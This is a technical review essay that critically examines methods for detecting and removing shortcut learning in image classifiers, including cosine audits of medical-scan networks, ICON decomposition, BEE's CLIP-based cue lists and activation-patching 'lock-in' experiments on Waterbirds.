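Wong and colleagues built a null distribution of the cosines to expect from unrelated tasks, so that they could tell which cosines were too high to be due to chance. They had trained a separate ResNet-50 for each metadata attribute. They pooled the heads of these networks and computed the cosines between weight vectors for different tasks. These cosines formed a narrow peak around zero.

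Separately trained networks are the wrong comparison because they have separate embeddings, and the seventeenth number in one need not represent the same thing as the seventeenth in another. Even two networks trained for the same task could have heads with a cosine near zero. In the analysis, the head and the probe share one embedding, so their weights could line up for reasons that can't arise between networks. A value outside the null distribution therefore doesn't show that the classifier uses the attribute. A better null distribution would come from probes fitted to the same frozen embeddings with the scanner labels shuffled. The balanced dataset is also a better control, because its head and probe share an encoder.

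### A head with no learned weights

Wong and colleagues then applied the method to SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts birth before 37 weeks from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its inputs are the image, a map of the anatomical structures in it, and the pixel spacing (the physical distance one pixel covers). SA-SonoNet has no trained head to compare with a probe. Instead, its encoder produces a 14 by 18 grid of numbers, which the network averages to get its prediction. Wong and colleagues treated the grid as an embedding of 252 numbers and represented the averaging by a weight vector of 252 ones.

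Leaving the projection aside, the cosine between this vector and a probe w is

(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₅₂) / (√252 |w|)

The cosine is largest when the probe weights every position equally, because the probe then computes the average, which is the preterm score. It is 0 when the probe's positive and negative weights cancel out, as they would if the probe compared the centre of the grid with the edges. Training never adjusted the vector of ones, so we can't use it to tell which features training favoured. If SA-SonoNet learned to use the scanner, it did so in the encoder, which would then produce higher or lower numbers in the grid depending on the scanner. A scanner could raise the whole grid slightly and change the contrast between two regions a lot. The best probe might then rely on the contrast and have a low cosine, even though the preterm score still changed with the scanner.

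The scanner had a low cosine, and its probe had an AUROC of 77.2. Cervical length had a moderate cosine, and its probe had an AUROC of 80.0. Wong and colleagues find this pattern reassuring because a short cervix is the standard clinical sign of risk. Pixel spacing also had a moderate cosine, and its probes reached AUROCs of about 95. They class it as an acquisition factor, along with the scanner and the hospital, but a network needs it to convert pixels into millimetres and so estimate cervical length. The cosine can't show whether the network uses pixel spacing for that purpose or as a clue to where a scan came from.

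Birth weight gave the oddest result, a high cosine even though its probe had an AUROC of only 61.2. Wong and colleagues call this "functionally meaningless" because the embedding contains so little information about birth weight. Their warning is sensible, since a cosine does not depend on the length of the vectors and does not measure how well a probe works.

But the explanation may simply be that babies born early weigh less. If a probe finds no other information about birth weight in an image of the cervix, it could use the preterm score instead. It would then point in nearly the same direction as the average and predict birth weight badly. That would be a false alarm like the one in the invented example, because a correlation between the labels would have turned the probe towards the head.

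### Does a low value rule out a shortcut?

Wong and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion from low cosines. They argue that if a network does worse on a new scanner even though the cosines are low, the method "rules out shortcut learning as the cause of a performance drop". They suggest that the new scanner may produce poorer images, or may render the same anatomy differently, so that the embeddings differ from those the head was trained on.

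The hypothetical miss could be a case of different rendering, since switching the scanner shifts the embedding along the anatomy head. It could equally be a shortcut. If the scanner predicted the plane in the training data, the encoder may have learned to add scanner information to the anatomy coordinate because this helped predict the plane. The cosine is 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

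Their own caveats also weaken the claim. The method handles one attribute at a time and assumes that the embedding encodes it linearly, but a real shortcut may combine several attributes nonlinearly. A low cosine is some evidence that the head doesn't use the direction that best identifies the scanner. The conclusion is probably still right for the ordinary plane classifier, mostly because the scanner didn't help predict the plane in its training data.

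### Removing the attribute

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) edited frozen embeddings of 230,697 chest X-rays from six pretrained networks. For each of 24 patient attributes, they used linear regression to estimate the part of the embedding that the attribute predicts, and subtracted it. They then trained a new linear classifier on what was left, for each of ten findings such as an enlarged heart, and measured how far its AUROC fell. Because the subtraction removes the whole average difference between groups, it would remove the shift (1, 2) that the scanner probe missed.

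How well a probe could decode an attribute was a poor predictor of how much removing that attribute lowered the AUROC for findings. Sex was the easiest to decode, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by less than 0.001. Race had a decoding AUROC of 0.83, and removing it caused a drop of 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018.

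These drops measure what a newly trained classifier loses, which may differ from what an existing head uses. The removal is also incomplete, since a small nonlinear network could still recover sex and race from the remaining embedding with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A drop doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut, either. About half of the variation in the drops was explained by how strongly the attribute and the finding were associated in the data. Heart failure can enlarge the heart, so subtracting everything that heart failure predicts also subtracts genuine signs of an enlarged heart. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as associational, not causal.

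They also compared accuracy across racial groups. The gaps in AUROC averaged 0.069, at least thirty times the drop from removing the linear signal for race. So a network can perform much worse for some groups than others even when its predictions barely depend on that signal.

### Accounting for all the attributes at once

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, attribute many false alarms to testing one concept at a time, where a concept is any labelled attribute, such as sex or scanner setting. If a network relies on sex, separate probes for income and body-mass index will make these look important too, because they are correlated with sex. Rane and colleagues instead measure how much of the variance in a layer's embeddings each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

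Let H be a table of embeddings with one row per image, and C a table of the same images' concepts and outcome. Partial least squares, a standard statistical method, finds a weighted mix of the columns of each table, with weights u and v of length 1, so that

Cov(Hu, Cv)

is as large as possible. Rane and colleagues subtract what this pair of mixes accounts for and repeat the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. They then share out the variance within each pair. Starting with the concept that has the largest weight in v, they add the concepts to a regression one by one and credit each only with the extra variance it explains. The importance of a concept c is the sum over all pairs:

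Imp(c) = Σᵢ |γᵢ|² ΔSSᵢ(c) / Var(H)

Here ΔSSᵢ(c) is the extra variance that c explains in pair i, and γᵢ measures how strongly the embedding follows that pair. The importances and an unexplained share add up to 1 at every layer, so layers can be compared.

The method can also use the network's final score instead of an embedding, and it then handles both invented cases correctly. On the biased data, anatomy accounts for the whole score and the scanner for none of it. In the case that the cosine missed, where each scanner contributes the same number of images and scanner and anatomy are uncorrelated, the scanner accounts for 20% of the variance.

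Rane and colleagues used a real skin-cancer classifier to create a false alarm like the invented one. They trained a network on images without microscope lens artifacts, then inserted the artifact into some of the audit images, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The network can't have learned to rely on an artifact it had never seen. Yet as the correlation rose, the linear probe's score for the lens grew to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

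They also trained networks on data in which up to 90% of the melanomas had the lens. By ICON's measure, the lens's share of the variance in the final scores that the listed concepts and diagnoses explained rose from about 0% to 43%. They also measured the lens's effect directly by comparing each network's accuracy on images with and without the inserted artifact. That difference rose to only 7 percentage points, so a share of variance should not be read as a share of correct answers.

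In simulations where each concept's true importance could be calculated, ICON had a clearly lower error than seven other methods in the layers before the output. At the output, a simple measure from multiple regression had a slightly lower error, 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. For an audit of the final score alone, accounting for the other concepts seems to matter more than ICON's particular method of doing so.

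The best evidence on real data comes from a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of the network's final score to sex than to any other concept, and essentially nothing further to drinking. A probe also ranked drinking and several health variables highly, so it was unclear whether the network had found a real sign of drinking. Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Most of the first network's accuracy above chance therefore depended on the correlation between sex and drinking.

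ICON avoids false alarms partly through a convention that assigns any variance two concepts both explain to the concept with the larger weight. If a real shortcut is strongly correlated with the diagnosis in the audit data, ICON may assign the shortcut's share to the diagnosis and miss the shortcut. The melanoma experiment doesn't test this risk, because Rane and colleagues audited all those networks on images where the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. Auditing on data where the suspected cue and the outcome are nearly independent would be safer.

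Rane and colleagues stress that ICON is observational and recommend checking its results with targeted tests. It also works only with listed and labelled concepts. In a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to age and left about 22% unexplained. That 22% could include the effects of an unlisted shortcut and the nonlinear effects of listed concepts, which ICON can't yet separate.

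## Firefighters and fire trucks: reading shortcuts from a classifier's weights

The methods researchers tried on medical scans work only for attributes that someone has already listed and labelled. A developer looking for the shortcuts a general photo classifier has learned usually has no such list, and would need one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes.

BEE (Bridging Explainability and Embeddings) automatically lists suspected shortcuts. *ConceptDrift* (Păduraru, Filipescu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version, *WASP* (2025) developed it further, and *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Paduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) gave it its present name. The method relies on CLIP's shared embedding space for images and phrases. A class's weight vector is in that space too, so one can look up which phrases it resembles.

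### From a class name to a list of suspects

Only a linear classification head is trained, while the encoder stays frozen. The weight vector w_k for class k starts as the text embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck". Training then adjusts the weights on the labelled images, rescaling each vector to length 1 after every step. The image embeddings also have length 1, so the model picks the class whose weight vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. If the name embeddings were already the best weights for the dataset, training would not change them. Otherwise the weights move, and Păduraru and colleagues expect them to move towards whatever separates the classes in the training data, including shortcuts.

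To produce candidate phrases, a captioning model describes the training images and a keyword extractor picks out short phrases from the captions. For text datasets, the phrases come straight from the texts. A language model then deletes any mention of the classes, so that "bird in a bamboo forest" becomes "bamboo forest". WordNet, a database of word meanings, is used to filter out broader and narrower terms, such as "pelican" for a bird class. This left 294 phrases for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet, where WordNet was the only filter.

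BEE scores each remaining phrase c for each class k:

score_k(c) = cos(w_k, v_c) − min_p cos(w_p, v_c)

Here v_c is the text embedding of the phrase, and the minimum runs over all classes p, including k. An invented example with three classes shows the arithmetic. The middle columns give the cosine between each phrase and each class's trained weights.

| Phrase | Fire truck | Ambulance | Peafowl | Score for fire truck |
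|---|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| flames | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| road | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| person | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| feather | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The subtraction pushes "person" down the list because "person" is about equally close to every class. BEE then plots the sorted scores, smooths the curve and cuts the list where the curve is farthest from a straight reference line. If that line joins the highest and lowest scores in this example, the curve is farthest from it at "person", so "firefighter", "flames" and "road" stay on the list.

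"Road" fits the list poorly because it is closer to the ambulance. The papers subtract the lowest cosine, which shows only that a phrase is closer to fire trucks than to some other class. The project's web page, bit-ml's *bee aware of spuriousness*, gives a stricter formula that subtracts the highest cosine among the other classes. "Road" would then score −0.06, and "flames" (0.17) would overtake "firefighter" (0.12). The formulas agree on every phrase that is closer to the class in question when there are only two classes, but they can produce quite different lists when there are a thousand.

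On ImageNet, the top phrases for "fire truck" were "firefighter spraying" (0.342), "group of firefighters" (0.335) and "firefighters" (0.331). Lower-ranked phrases included "hydrant spraying" (0.268) and "farmall parked" (0.259). Farmall is a make of tractor.

These scores compare weights with phrases, but the classifier's input is pictures. Păduraru and colleagues connect the two with an inequality. For an image embedding z,

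cos(z, w_k) ≥ cos(z, v_c) − √(2(1 − cos(w_k, v_c)))

The square root is the distance between the weight vector and the phrase. If that distance is very small, any picture that matches the phrase must also match the class. For a picture that has a cosine of 0.3 with "firefighter", the right-hand side is positive only if the phrase and the weights have a cosine above 0.955. If their cosine is 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.7, which rules out almost nothing. So the inequality makes the score a reasonable heuristic, but a high score doesn't prove that firefighters change the classifier's prediction.

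### Why the method needs no counterexamples

Leaving aside the rescaling and other refinements, a training step moves a class's weights in the direction

Σⱼ (yⱼₖ − pⱼₖ) zⱼ

where zⱼ is the embedding of training image j, yⱼₖ is 1 if the image belongs to class k and 0 if it doesn't, and pⱼₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Pictures of fire trucks pull the "fire truck" weights towards their own embeddings. Pictures of other things push the weights away, to the extent that the model mistakes them for fire trucks. If firefighters appear in many of the fire truck pictures and in few others, the pull towards firefighters adds up. It does so even if the dataset contains no picture of firefighters without a truck.

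Methods based on errors need a validation picture that shows firefighters without a fire truck. B2T (Younghyun Kim et al., 2024) captions validation images and looks for words that are more common in the captions of images the model misclassifies than in those of images it classifies correctly. This works on Waterbirds because the validation set includes birds on the wrong background. If every validation picture with firefighters also contains a fire truck, a model that relies on firefighters classifies all of those pictures correctly, so B2T has no errors that could reveal the shortcut.

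Other methods look for phrases unusually common in one class's training images, in some cases by splitting each embedding into a few concepts. They don't need examples of the model's mistakes, but they describe the data, not the model. Păduraru and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on part of Spawrious, a dataset designed to teach shortcuts in training and expose them in testing, and the model still classified 96% of the test images correctly. Warning of a shortcut based on correlations in that training set would have been a false alarm. Averaging over a large dataset can also hide a rare phrase.

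The evidence that BEE's lists beat B2T's is weaker where both methods work. Păduraru and colleagues compared them by adding the discovered words to CLIP's prompts, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest", and assigning each image the class of its best-matching prompt. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 35.2% with plain prompts, 48.1% with B2T's words and 55.3% with words from the 2024 version of their method. The later version, with a new filter and cut-off, reached 50.3%, only about two points above B2T.

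The gain also depended on prompting each class with both classes' suspected shortcuts. When waterbirds got only watery prompts and landbirds only woodland ones, worst-group accuracy fell to 16.7%. That makes sense, because such prompts reinforce the shortcut. But the comparison uses CLIP without a trained head, so it tests whether the words make good prompts and is only weak evidence about what the trained head relied on.

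### A peafowl among firemen

For direct evidence, Păduraru and colleagues generated images from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair asked for an animal alone, and the other added something that BEE had listed as a suspected shortcut for a different class. They made 1,000 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev, checked by hand that the images matched the prompts, and classified them with a CLIP model fitted to ImageNet.

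| Animal | Added to the picture | Correct alone | Correct with the addition | Class BEE pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |
| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper in a chair | 47.5% | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |

The model never predicted the classes in the last column for images of the animal alone. No generated image contained a fire truck, a lobster or a crossword, and ImageNet has no class for firemen, so "peafowl" was the correct label for images from the first pair of prompts.

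The peafowl result is strong evidence of reliance. People in the picture might make a bird harder to recognise, but they wouldn't make it look like a fire truck. The results for the dogs are less clear. In both cases, the classifier assigned more than half of the altered pictures to classes other than the dog and the one BEE pointed to. Something else in the longer prompts, such as the pasta or the chair, probably mattered too. Pictures of peafowl next to plumbers, for example, would have helped separate the effect of firemen from that of people in general.

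Generated images may contain oddities that mislead a classifier. Păduraru and colleagues reply that the model recognised the lone animals about as well as it recognises real ones. They also made 40 images with ChatGPT-4o, half showing a peafowl alone and half showing one with a firefighter. Accuracy was 100% without the firefighter and 50% with one, and every mistake was "fire truck". They report the same pattern in real photographs from a news search. So the effect doesn't depend on one generator, but its size may, since the model got 5% of the FLUX pictures with a firefighter right and 50% of the ChatGPT ones. The 95-point drop with FLUX is therefore a poor estimate of how often real firefighters would cause a mistake.

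They then ran the FLUX pictures through dozens of other networks trained on ImageNet. All of them recognised virtually every lone peafowl. When the pictures also included firemen, the recognition rate of AlexNet, an old and simple network, fell by 95.4 points to 4.6%. The rate for Swin-B, a transformer, fell by 18.5 points to 81.5%, the best result in the paper's main table of ten networks.

The shortcut's effect appears weaker in the full list in the appendix. The best network there, a large transformer called ViT-H/14, still recognised 99.7% of the peafowl among firemen. The appendix also lists several sets of trained weights for some networks, and when one of those networks is in the main table, the table shows the set that did worst on this test. ResNet-50 scored 30.1% with one set and 80.1% with another, and RegNet-X-32GF scored 66.1% and 97.4%. Păduraru and colleagues single out ViT-L/16,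 which scored 55.9%, as a large transformer that the shortcut heavily influences, but it scored 92.1% and 97.4% with two other sets of weights.

These tables list only accuracy, so they don't show how many of the mistakes were "fire truck". One large network recognised 67.8% of the Bernese mountain dogs with shrimp and pasta added to the pictures and 54.4% without, an improvement that the lobster shortcut can't explain.

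BEE also works on text. Paduraru and colleagues applied it to notes from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and found shortcuts that make a classifier miss findings the patient has. These false negatives are more dangerous here than false positives, since a doctor who trusts the classifier may not treat the patient.

### Training when every example follows the shortcut

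If BEE's phrases really describe what the weights rely on, discouraging the weights from using them should help. Păduraru and colleagues tested this in an extreme case. They removed the minority groups from the training data, so that the cue and the class always went together. For each phrase b on BEE's list, they added a penalty to the training loss:

(τ²/N) Σₖ (w_k · v_b − m_b)²

N is the number of classes, m_b is the average of w_k · v_b over the classes, and τ is a scaling constant from CLIP. The penalty is zero when every class's weights are equally similar to the phrase, which is also when BEE would give the phrase a score of zero for every class. The control experiment applied the same penalty to phrases drawn at random from the filtered candidates.

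The table shows worst-group accuracy. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the classifier had to label as offensive or not. GroupDRO, a training method from Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| GroupDRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
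| Penalty on BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

GroupDRO couldn't help because the groups it would have favoured were gone. On Waterbirds, the gain from random phrases was within the variation between runs of standard training, about 6 points either way. BEE's phrases did 11 points better than random ones, and also beat the 50.4% that the same penalty achieved with phrases from a method that analyses only the data. This is good evidence that BEE's phrases are relevant to the trained weights, in a setting where B2T would have had nothing to analyse.

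The penalty is less impressive as a repair. Random guessing between two classes would get 50% in every group, so 57.9% on the bird task is only slightly better than chance, and 10.4% on CelebA is far worse. BEE had found the right cue on CelebA, since its phrases for dark hair included "man" and "actor", but it listed nothing for blond hair.

The penalty may have failed because it acts only along the text embeddings of the listed phrases. Portraits of men and women may differ in many other directions, which the head can still use. If so, naming a cue correctly is not enough to remove it, especially when the training data contains no examples that contradict it.

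### Pilots and ballpoint pens

On ImageNet, the top phrase for "ballpoint pen" is "wearing a pilot", with a score of 0.363, just ahead of "markers" and "sharpie". The phrase more likely ranks first because Pilot is a brand of pen than because many training photographs of pens match it. CLIP was trained on captions from the web, and could have placed "pilot" and "pen" close together before any training on ImageNet labels.

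BEE's score doesn't distinguish such a case from a shortcut in the training data, because it uses only the final weights and not the drift that gave *ConceptDrift* its name. Păduraru and colleagues also tried scoring phrases by how much closer the weights had moved to them during training. These phrases made worse prompts, with 48.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds compared with 55.3% for the final-weights score, and they kept the final-weights score. That was a sensible choice for writing prompts, but the change during training is more informative for tracing a cue to its source, since a phrase that was just as close to the weights before training must rank highly because of CLIP.

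The same doubt applies to firefighters, because "firefighter" and "fire truck" are related in any large body of text. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's pictures without captions, so its mistakes can't come from CLIP's text training. If many of them were "fire truck", the association must come from ImageNet. But the ViT-H/14 that scored 99.7% consists of frozen pretrained layers and a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet, the same arrangement that BEE examines. The same labels seem to have produced a severe shortcut with one embedding and almost none with another. Running the peafowl pictures through CLIP with its embeddings of the class names as the untrained weights would show how much of the problem ImageNet training added.

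This also limits what BEE can show about someone else's model. The weights it reads belong to a linear probe on a foundation model (a large pretrained network such as CLIP), not to the network a developer has deployed. Paduraru and colleagues answer that the shortcuts persist when all of the foundation model's layers are retrained, and that they transfer to other networks. The peafowl results support this for many networks, but the failures ranged from almost total to almost none, so each network needs its own test.

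The list can miss some cues. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captioning models leave out details of a picture, and that a foundation model's embedding may lose pixel-level cues. For example, a captioning model is unlikely to write "taken with a Voluson E10" for an ultrasound image, and even if it did, CLIP's embedding might not contain the scanner type.

They respond to worries about the captioning model, the language model and WordNet by arguing that these only propose and filter candidates, while the main signal comes from the geometry of weights and embeddings. Replacing the language model, Llama 3.1, with GPT-3.5 Turbo only lowered worst-group accuracy in the Waterbirds prompt test from 50.3% to 49.5%. They also report no sign that the filter deleted real shortcuts, because BEE kept finding new ones. But phrases the filter deletes are never scored, so finding many shortcuts doesn't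 show that none were deleted.

The filter also determines what counts as a shortcut, and a person still has to read the list and judge its entries. "Osprey" stays on the list for "bald eagle" because an osprey is a different bird, but confusing two birds of prey is an ordinary mistake, not a reliance on scenery. The list for offensive comments includes "troll" and "hate", which many people would consider part of what makes a comment offensive.

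It is also unknown how many of the listed phrases would change a prediction. The researchers tested three phrases with generated images, and they picked those three from the lists for a thousand classes. Generating images for phrases drawn at random from the top and bottom of the lists would show how well the score predicts the classifier's reliance on a phrase.

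## Bird backgrounds followed through the layers of an image classifier

BEE's weights act on the finished embedding, so they can't show where in the encoder a background starts to affect the prediction. Activation patching can test this one layer at a time. A researcher runs a trained network on two versions of an input, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the prediction changes, the copied part carried information the prediction depends on. Huang and Chang did this when they replaced internal states in their shape-counting network, and researchers also use the technique on text models.

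Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used it to follow the backgrounds in Waterbirds. For each picture, they made a copy with the same bird in the same place but a new background, and ran both through the network. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the original run's states at the background's positions with those from the copy's run, leaving the bird's positions alone. At a shallow layer, this should undo the effect of the original background, but it will stop working at layers where enough information about the background has already moved to other positions.

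They kept only the pairs in which changing the cue lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. About half of the candidate pairs met this threshold. This excludes pictures whose background counts against the prediction, because changing that background raises the score.

### Locality and withdrawability

Let h⁺(u) be the network's state at position u in the original run, and h⁻(u) the state at the same position and layer in the copy's run. Locality is the share of the total difference between the runs that still lies at the cue's positions:

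L = Σ_cue |h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)| / Σ_all |h⁺(u) − h⁻(u)|

Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the score that patching undoes. If s⁺ is the original score and s⁻ the copy's score for the same class, then

W = (s⁺ − s_patched) / (s⁺ − s⁻)

In an invented example, a waterbird on water has a score of 6 for "waterbird" and the same bird on land has a score of 2, so the background's effect is 4.

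| Layer | Difference at background | Difference elsewhere | Locality | Score after patching | Withdrawability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.05 |

At layer 3, the background's positions hold 4 of the 10 units of difference, so locality is 0.4. Patching them lowers the score by 2.8, which is 0.7 of the background's effect.

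Locality falls before withdrawability because it counts every difference, including those that don't affect the score. Once a layer mixes neighbouring positions, a new background also changes the states at the bird's positions, though much of that change may not affect the answer. Withdrawability falls only when the information that later layers use has left the background's positions.

Wang and Lu's thresholds also bias the result towards this order. They count locality as having fallen at the layer where it reaches half its starting value, but count withdrawability as having fallen only when it reaches 0.20. If both measures fell along the same gradual curve, locality would still count as falling first.

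Wang and Lu say that the evidence has "locked in" at the first of three consecutive measured layers where withdrawability is at or below 0.20. In the example this is layer 4. The term sounds more final than the measurement supports, because the background's effect can still be removed, though not by replacing the states at the background's positions alone. If a researcher replaced the states at every position after layer 4, the remaining layers would receive exactly what they received in the copy's run, and the score would be 2.

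Those positions may still contribute. Suppose the network needs only one sign of water, and by layer 4 that sign is present both in the background and at the bird's positions. Patching either place alone would leave the answer unchanged. Low withdrawability therefore shows only that patching the original location isn't enough to undo the effect, and the network may still be using that location.

### Where lock-in happens

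Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 12 blocks. They used Waterbirds and a second dataset, UrbanCars, whose composite pictures each combine an urban or country car with a background and an extra object. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95% of the training pictures. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the first measured layer to 1 at the last.

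| Dataset and network | Locality fell first | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Two other datasets gave similar figures, with lock-in in 83.8% to 88.9% of pairs. The depth at which lock-in occurs depends partly on how far withdrawability must fall to count as lock-in. Averaged over the main datasets and networks, the median depth is 0.69 with a threshold of 0.10 and 0.56 with a threshold of 0.30.

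Some of the loss of control in the transformer follows from its architecture. ViT-B/16 has a position for each patch of the picture plus a class token, and in its standard form the classification head reads only the class token. Wang and Lu never patch the class token, so patching the picture's positions after the last block can't change the answer, and withdrawability there has to be 0. The experiment's main contribution is the finding that lock-in on Waterbirds typically comes around the seventh block.

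ResNet-50 has no class token and averages the states at all positions. A low withdrawability after the last block would therefore mean that the bird's few positions carry more than 80% of the background's effect on the score. That is possible, because by then each position draws on a large part of the picture, but it would be surprising when the background covers most of the grid.

One control experiment makes this harder to accept. Wang and Lu widened the masks by up to four rings of positions to check that they weren't too tight, and they report that lock-in came later but remained common. ResNet-50's deeper grids are only 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 positions. A bird surrounded by background would have to be at least nine positions wide and nine tall for a background mask widened by four rings to leave any position unpatched. With a smaller bird, the widened mask covers the whole grid, which makes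 withdrawability exactly 1 and lock-in impossible. The reported result therefore doesn't fit the described procedure unless most of the birds were very large or the widening had a limit.

### Evidence Reset

Wang and Lu also built Evidence Reset, a repair for use when no copy of the picture with a different background is available. They freeze the classifier and train two small networks. The first takes the picture and the cue's mask as input and selects either a layer to edit or no edit at all. The second deletes that layer's states at the cue's positions and fills them in from the surrounding states, to approximate the states such a copy would have produced.

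During training, the layer to target is the one before lock-in with the highest value of (1 − L)W. In the invented example, that is layer 3, which scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while layer 2 scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. By layer 3 the cue has begun to spread, but patching its original positions still works.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the two networks.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
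|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| New head fitted to balanced data | 89.8% | 66.2% |
| GroupDRO | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Reset at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Evidence Reset uses a mask of the cue for every test picture, while the new head and GroupDRO do not, so the fairer comparison is with a reset at one fixed layer, which uses the same masks and training pairs. Compared with that fixed-layer reset, choosing the layer for each picture added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

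To test whether lock-in marks a meaningful boundary, Wang and Lu applied the trained reset at every layer. They used the correct labels and the copies' predictions to pick the best layer on each side of lock-in. Resetting at the best earlier layer gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than resetting at the best later one. The best layer overall came before lock-in in 83.4% to 91.0% of cases.

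These figures overstate the importance of the lock-in boundary. Lock-in occurs at a depth of about 0.6, so roughly 60% of the layers come before it. Even a randomly chosen layer would usually be an early one, and there are more early layers in which to find one that works. The change is more gradual when layers are chosen by their position relative to lock-in, not by whether the reset works. The reset gave the right answer in 94.1% of cases one layer before lock-in, 91.8% at lock-in and 89.2% one layer after.

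Training may also explain part of that drop. Wang and Lu trained the reset only at target layers, which by definition come before lock-in for a given picture. A late layer for one picture can be a target layer for another, so the later layers got some training, but not on pictures that had already locked in. Training a reset equally at all layers would show how much of the drop comes from lock-in itself.

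### The opposite background as a reference

Wang and Lu made the Waterbirds copies by replacing water backgrounds with land and land backgrounds with water, so the copies still contain a background cue. With head B from the invented two-head example, removing the shortcut should lower a waterbird's score on a water background from 3 to 1. Wang and Lu's "cue-free" target is instead the score on a land background, −1, which is a mistake caused by the shortcut.

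This makes the repair results difficult to explain. If a method made every prediction match the one for the opposite background, waterbirds on water would get the predictions of waterbirds on land, and vice versa. The groups would swap accuracies, leaving worst-group accuracy about as low as before. Evidence Reset also trains on the correct labels, which could account for the improvement, but Wang and Lu report that omitting the labels lowers worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

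They also patched in the copy's own states at the best layer for each picture, with no learned repair. Averaged over both datasets and networks, the resulting predictions were very close to those for the copies. Accuracy on pictures that follow the shortcut fell only from 98.2% to 97.1%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.5%. By the argument above, the drop should have been much larger, at least where the cue was a background. UrbanCars can explain some of this difference, because the copies for its object cue only remove the object, but its backgrounds are also replaced with the opposite kind.

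The choice of reference also affects Wang and Lu's conclusion about decodability. They used a method that erases whatever a linear probe could use to identify the cue, and probe accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, close to guessing. But the predictions still differed from those for the copies, and the remaining distance was 0.28 times the original. Wang and Lu conclude that a cue can become almost undecodable and still influence the answer.

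That may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it for backgrounds. Erasing the background perfectly would leave a neutral prediction, somewhere between the predictions for water and land. Under head B, perfect erasure would leave a distance of 0.39 if we turn the scores into probabilities in the usual way and use Wang and Lu's distance measure. A picture with a plain grey background would be a better reference for this test, although the network may handle such an unusual picture oddly.

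The lock-in depths seem less sensitive to the reference. Wang and Lu repeated the measurement with backgrounds drawn at random instead of from the opposite kind. Among 2,312 pairs that locked in under both methods, the two depths had a rank correlation of 0.79 and differed by at most a tenth of the network in 60.3% of them.

Changing a background can also alter other parts of a picture, though the composites in Waterbirds largely avoid this problem. In an ordinary photograph, water also affects the light on a bird and its reflection, so a copy with the bird's pixels unchanged would keep part of the cue. For one of the additional datasets, Wang and Lu had to cut out the animals and fill in new backgrounds automatically. Their checks rejected 7.2% of these copies for faults such as damage to the animal.

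Patching creates internal states that no picture would produce. At layer 3 in the invented example, the background's positions encode land while the bird's positions still encode traces of water. The later layers never received this mixture in training, so their response may partly reflect the mismatch. Wang and Lu take the replacement states from a matching picture because zeros or random noise would be even more unusual. Comparing networks trained with and without the shortcut would avoid mixed states.

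Wang and Lu's controls are somewhat reassuring. Neither replacing water with other water nor patching an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the cue produced the same pattern of falling locality and withdrawability. But the random control can't be used on many of the Waterbirds pictures, because their backgrounds fill more than half of the picture and leave too few positions outside the cue.

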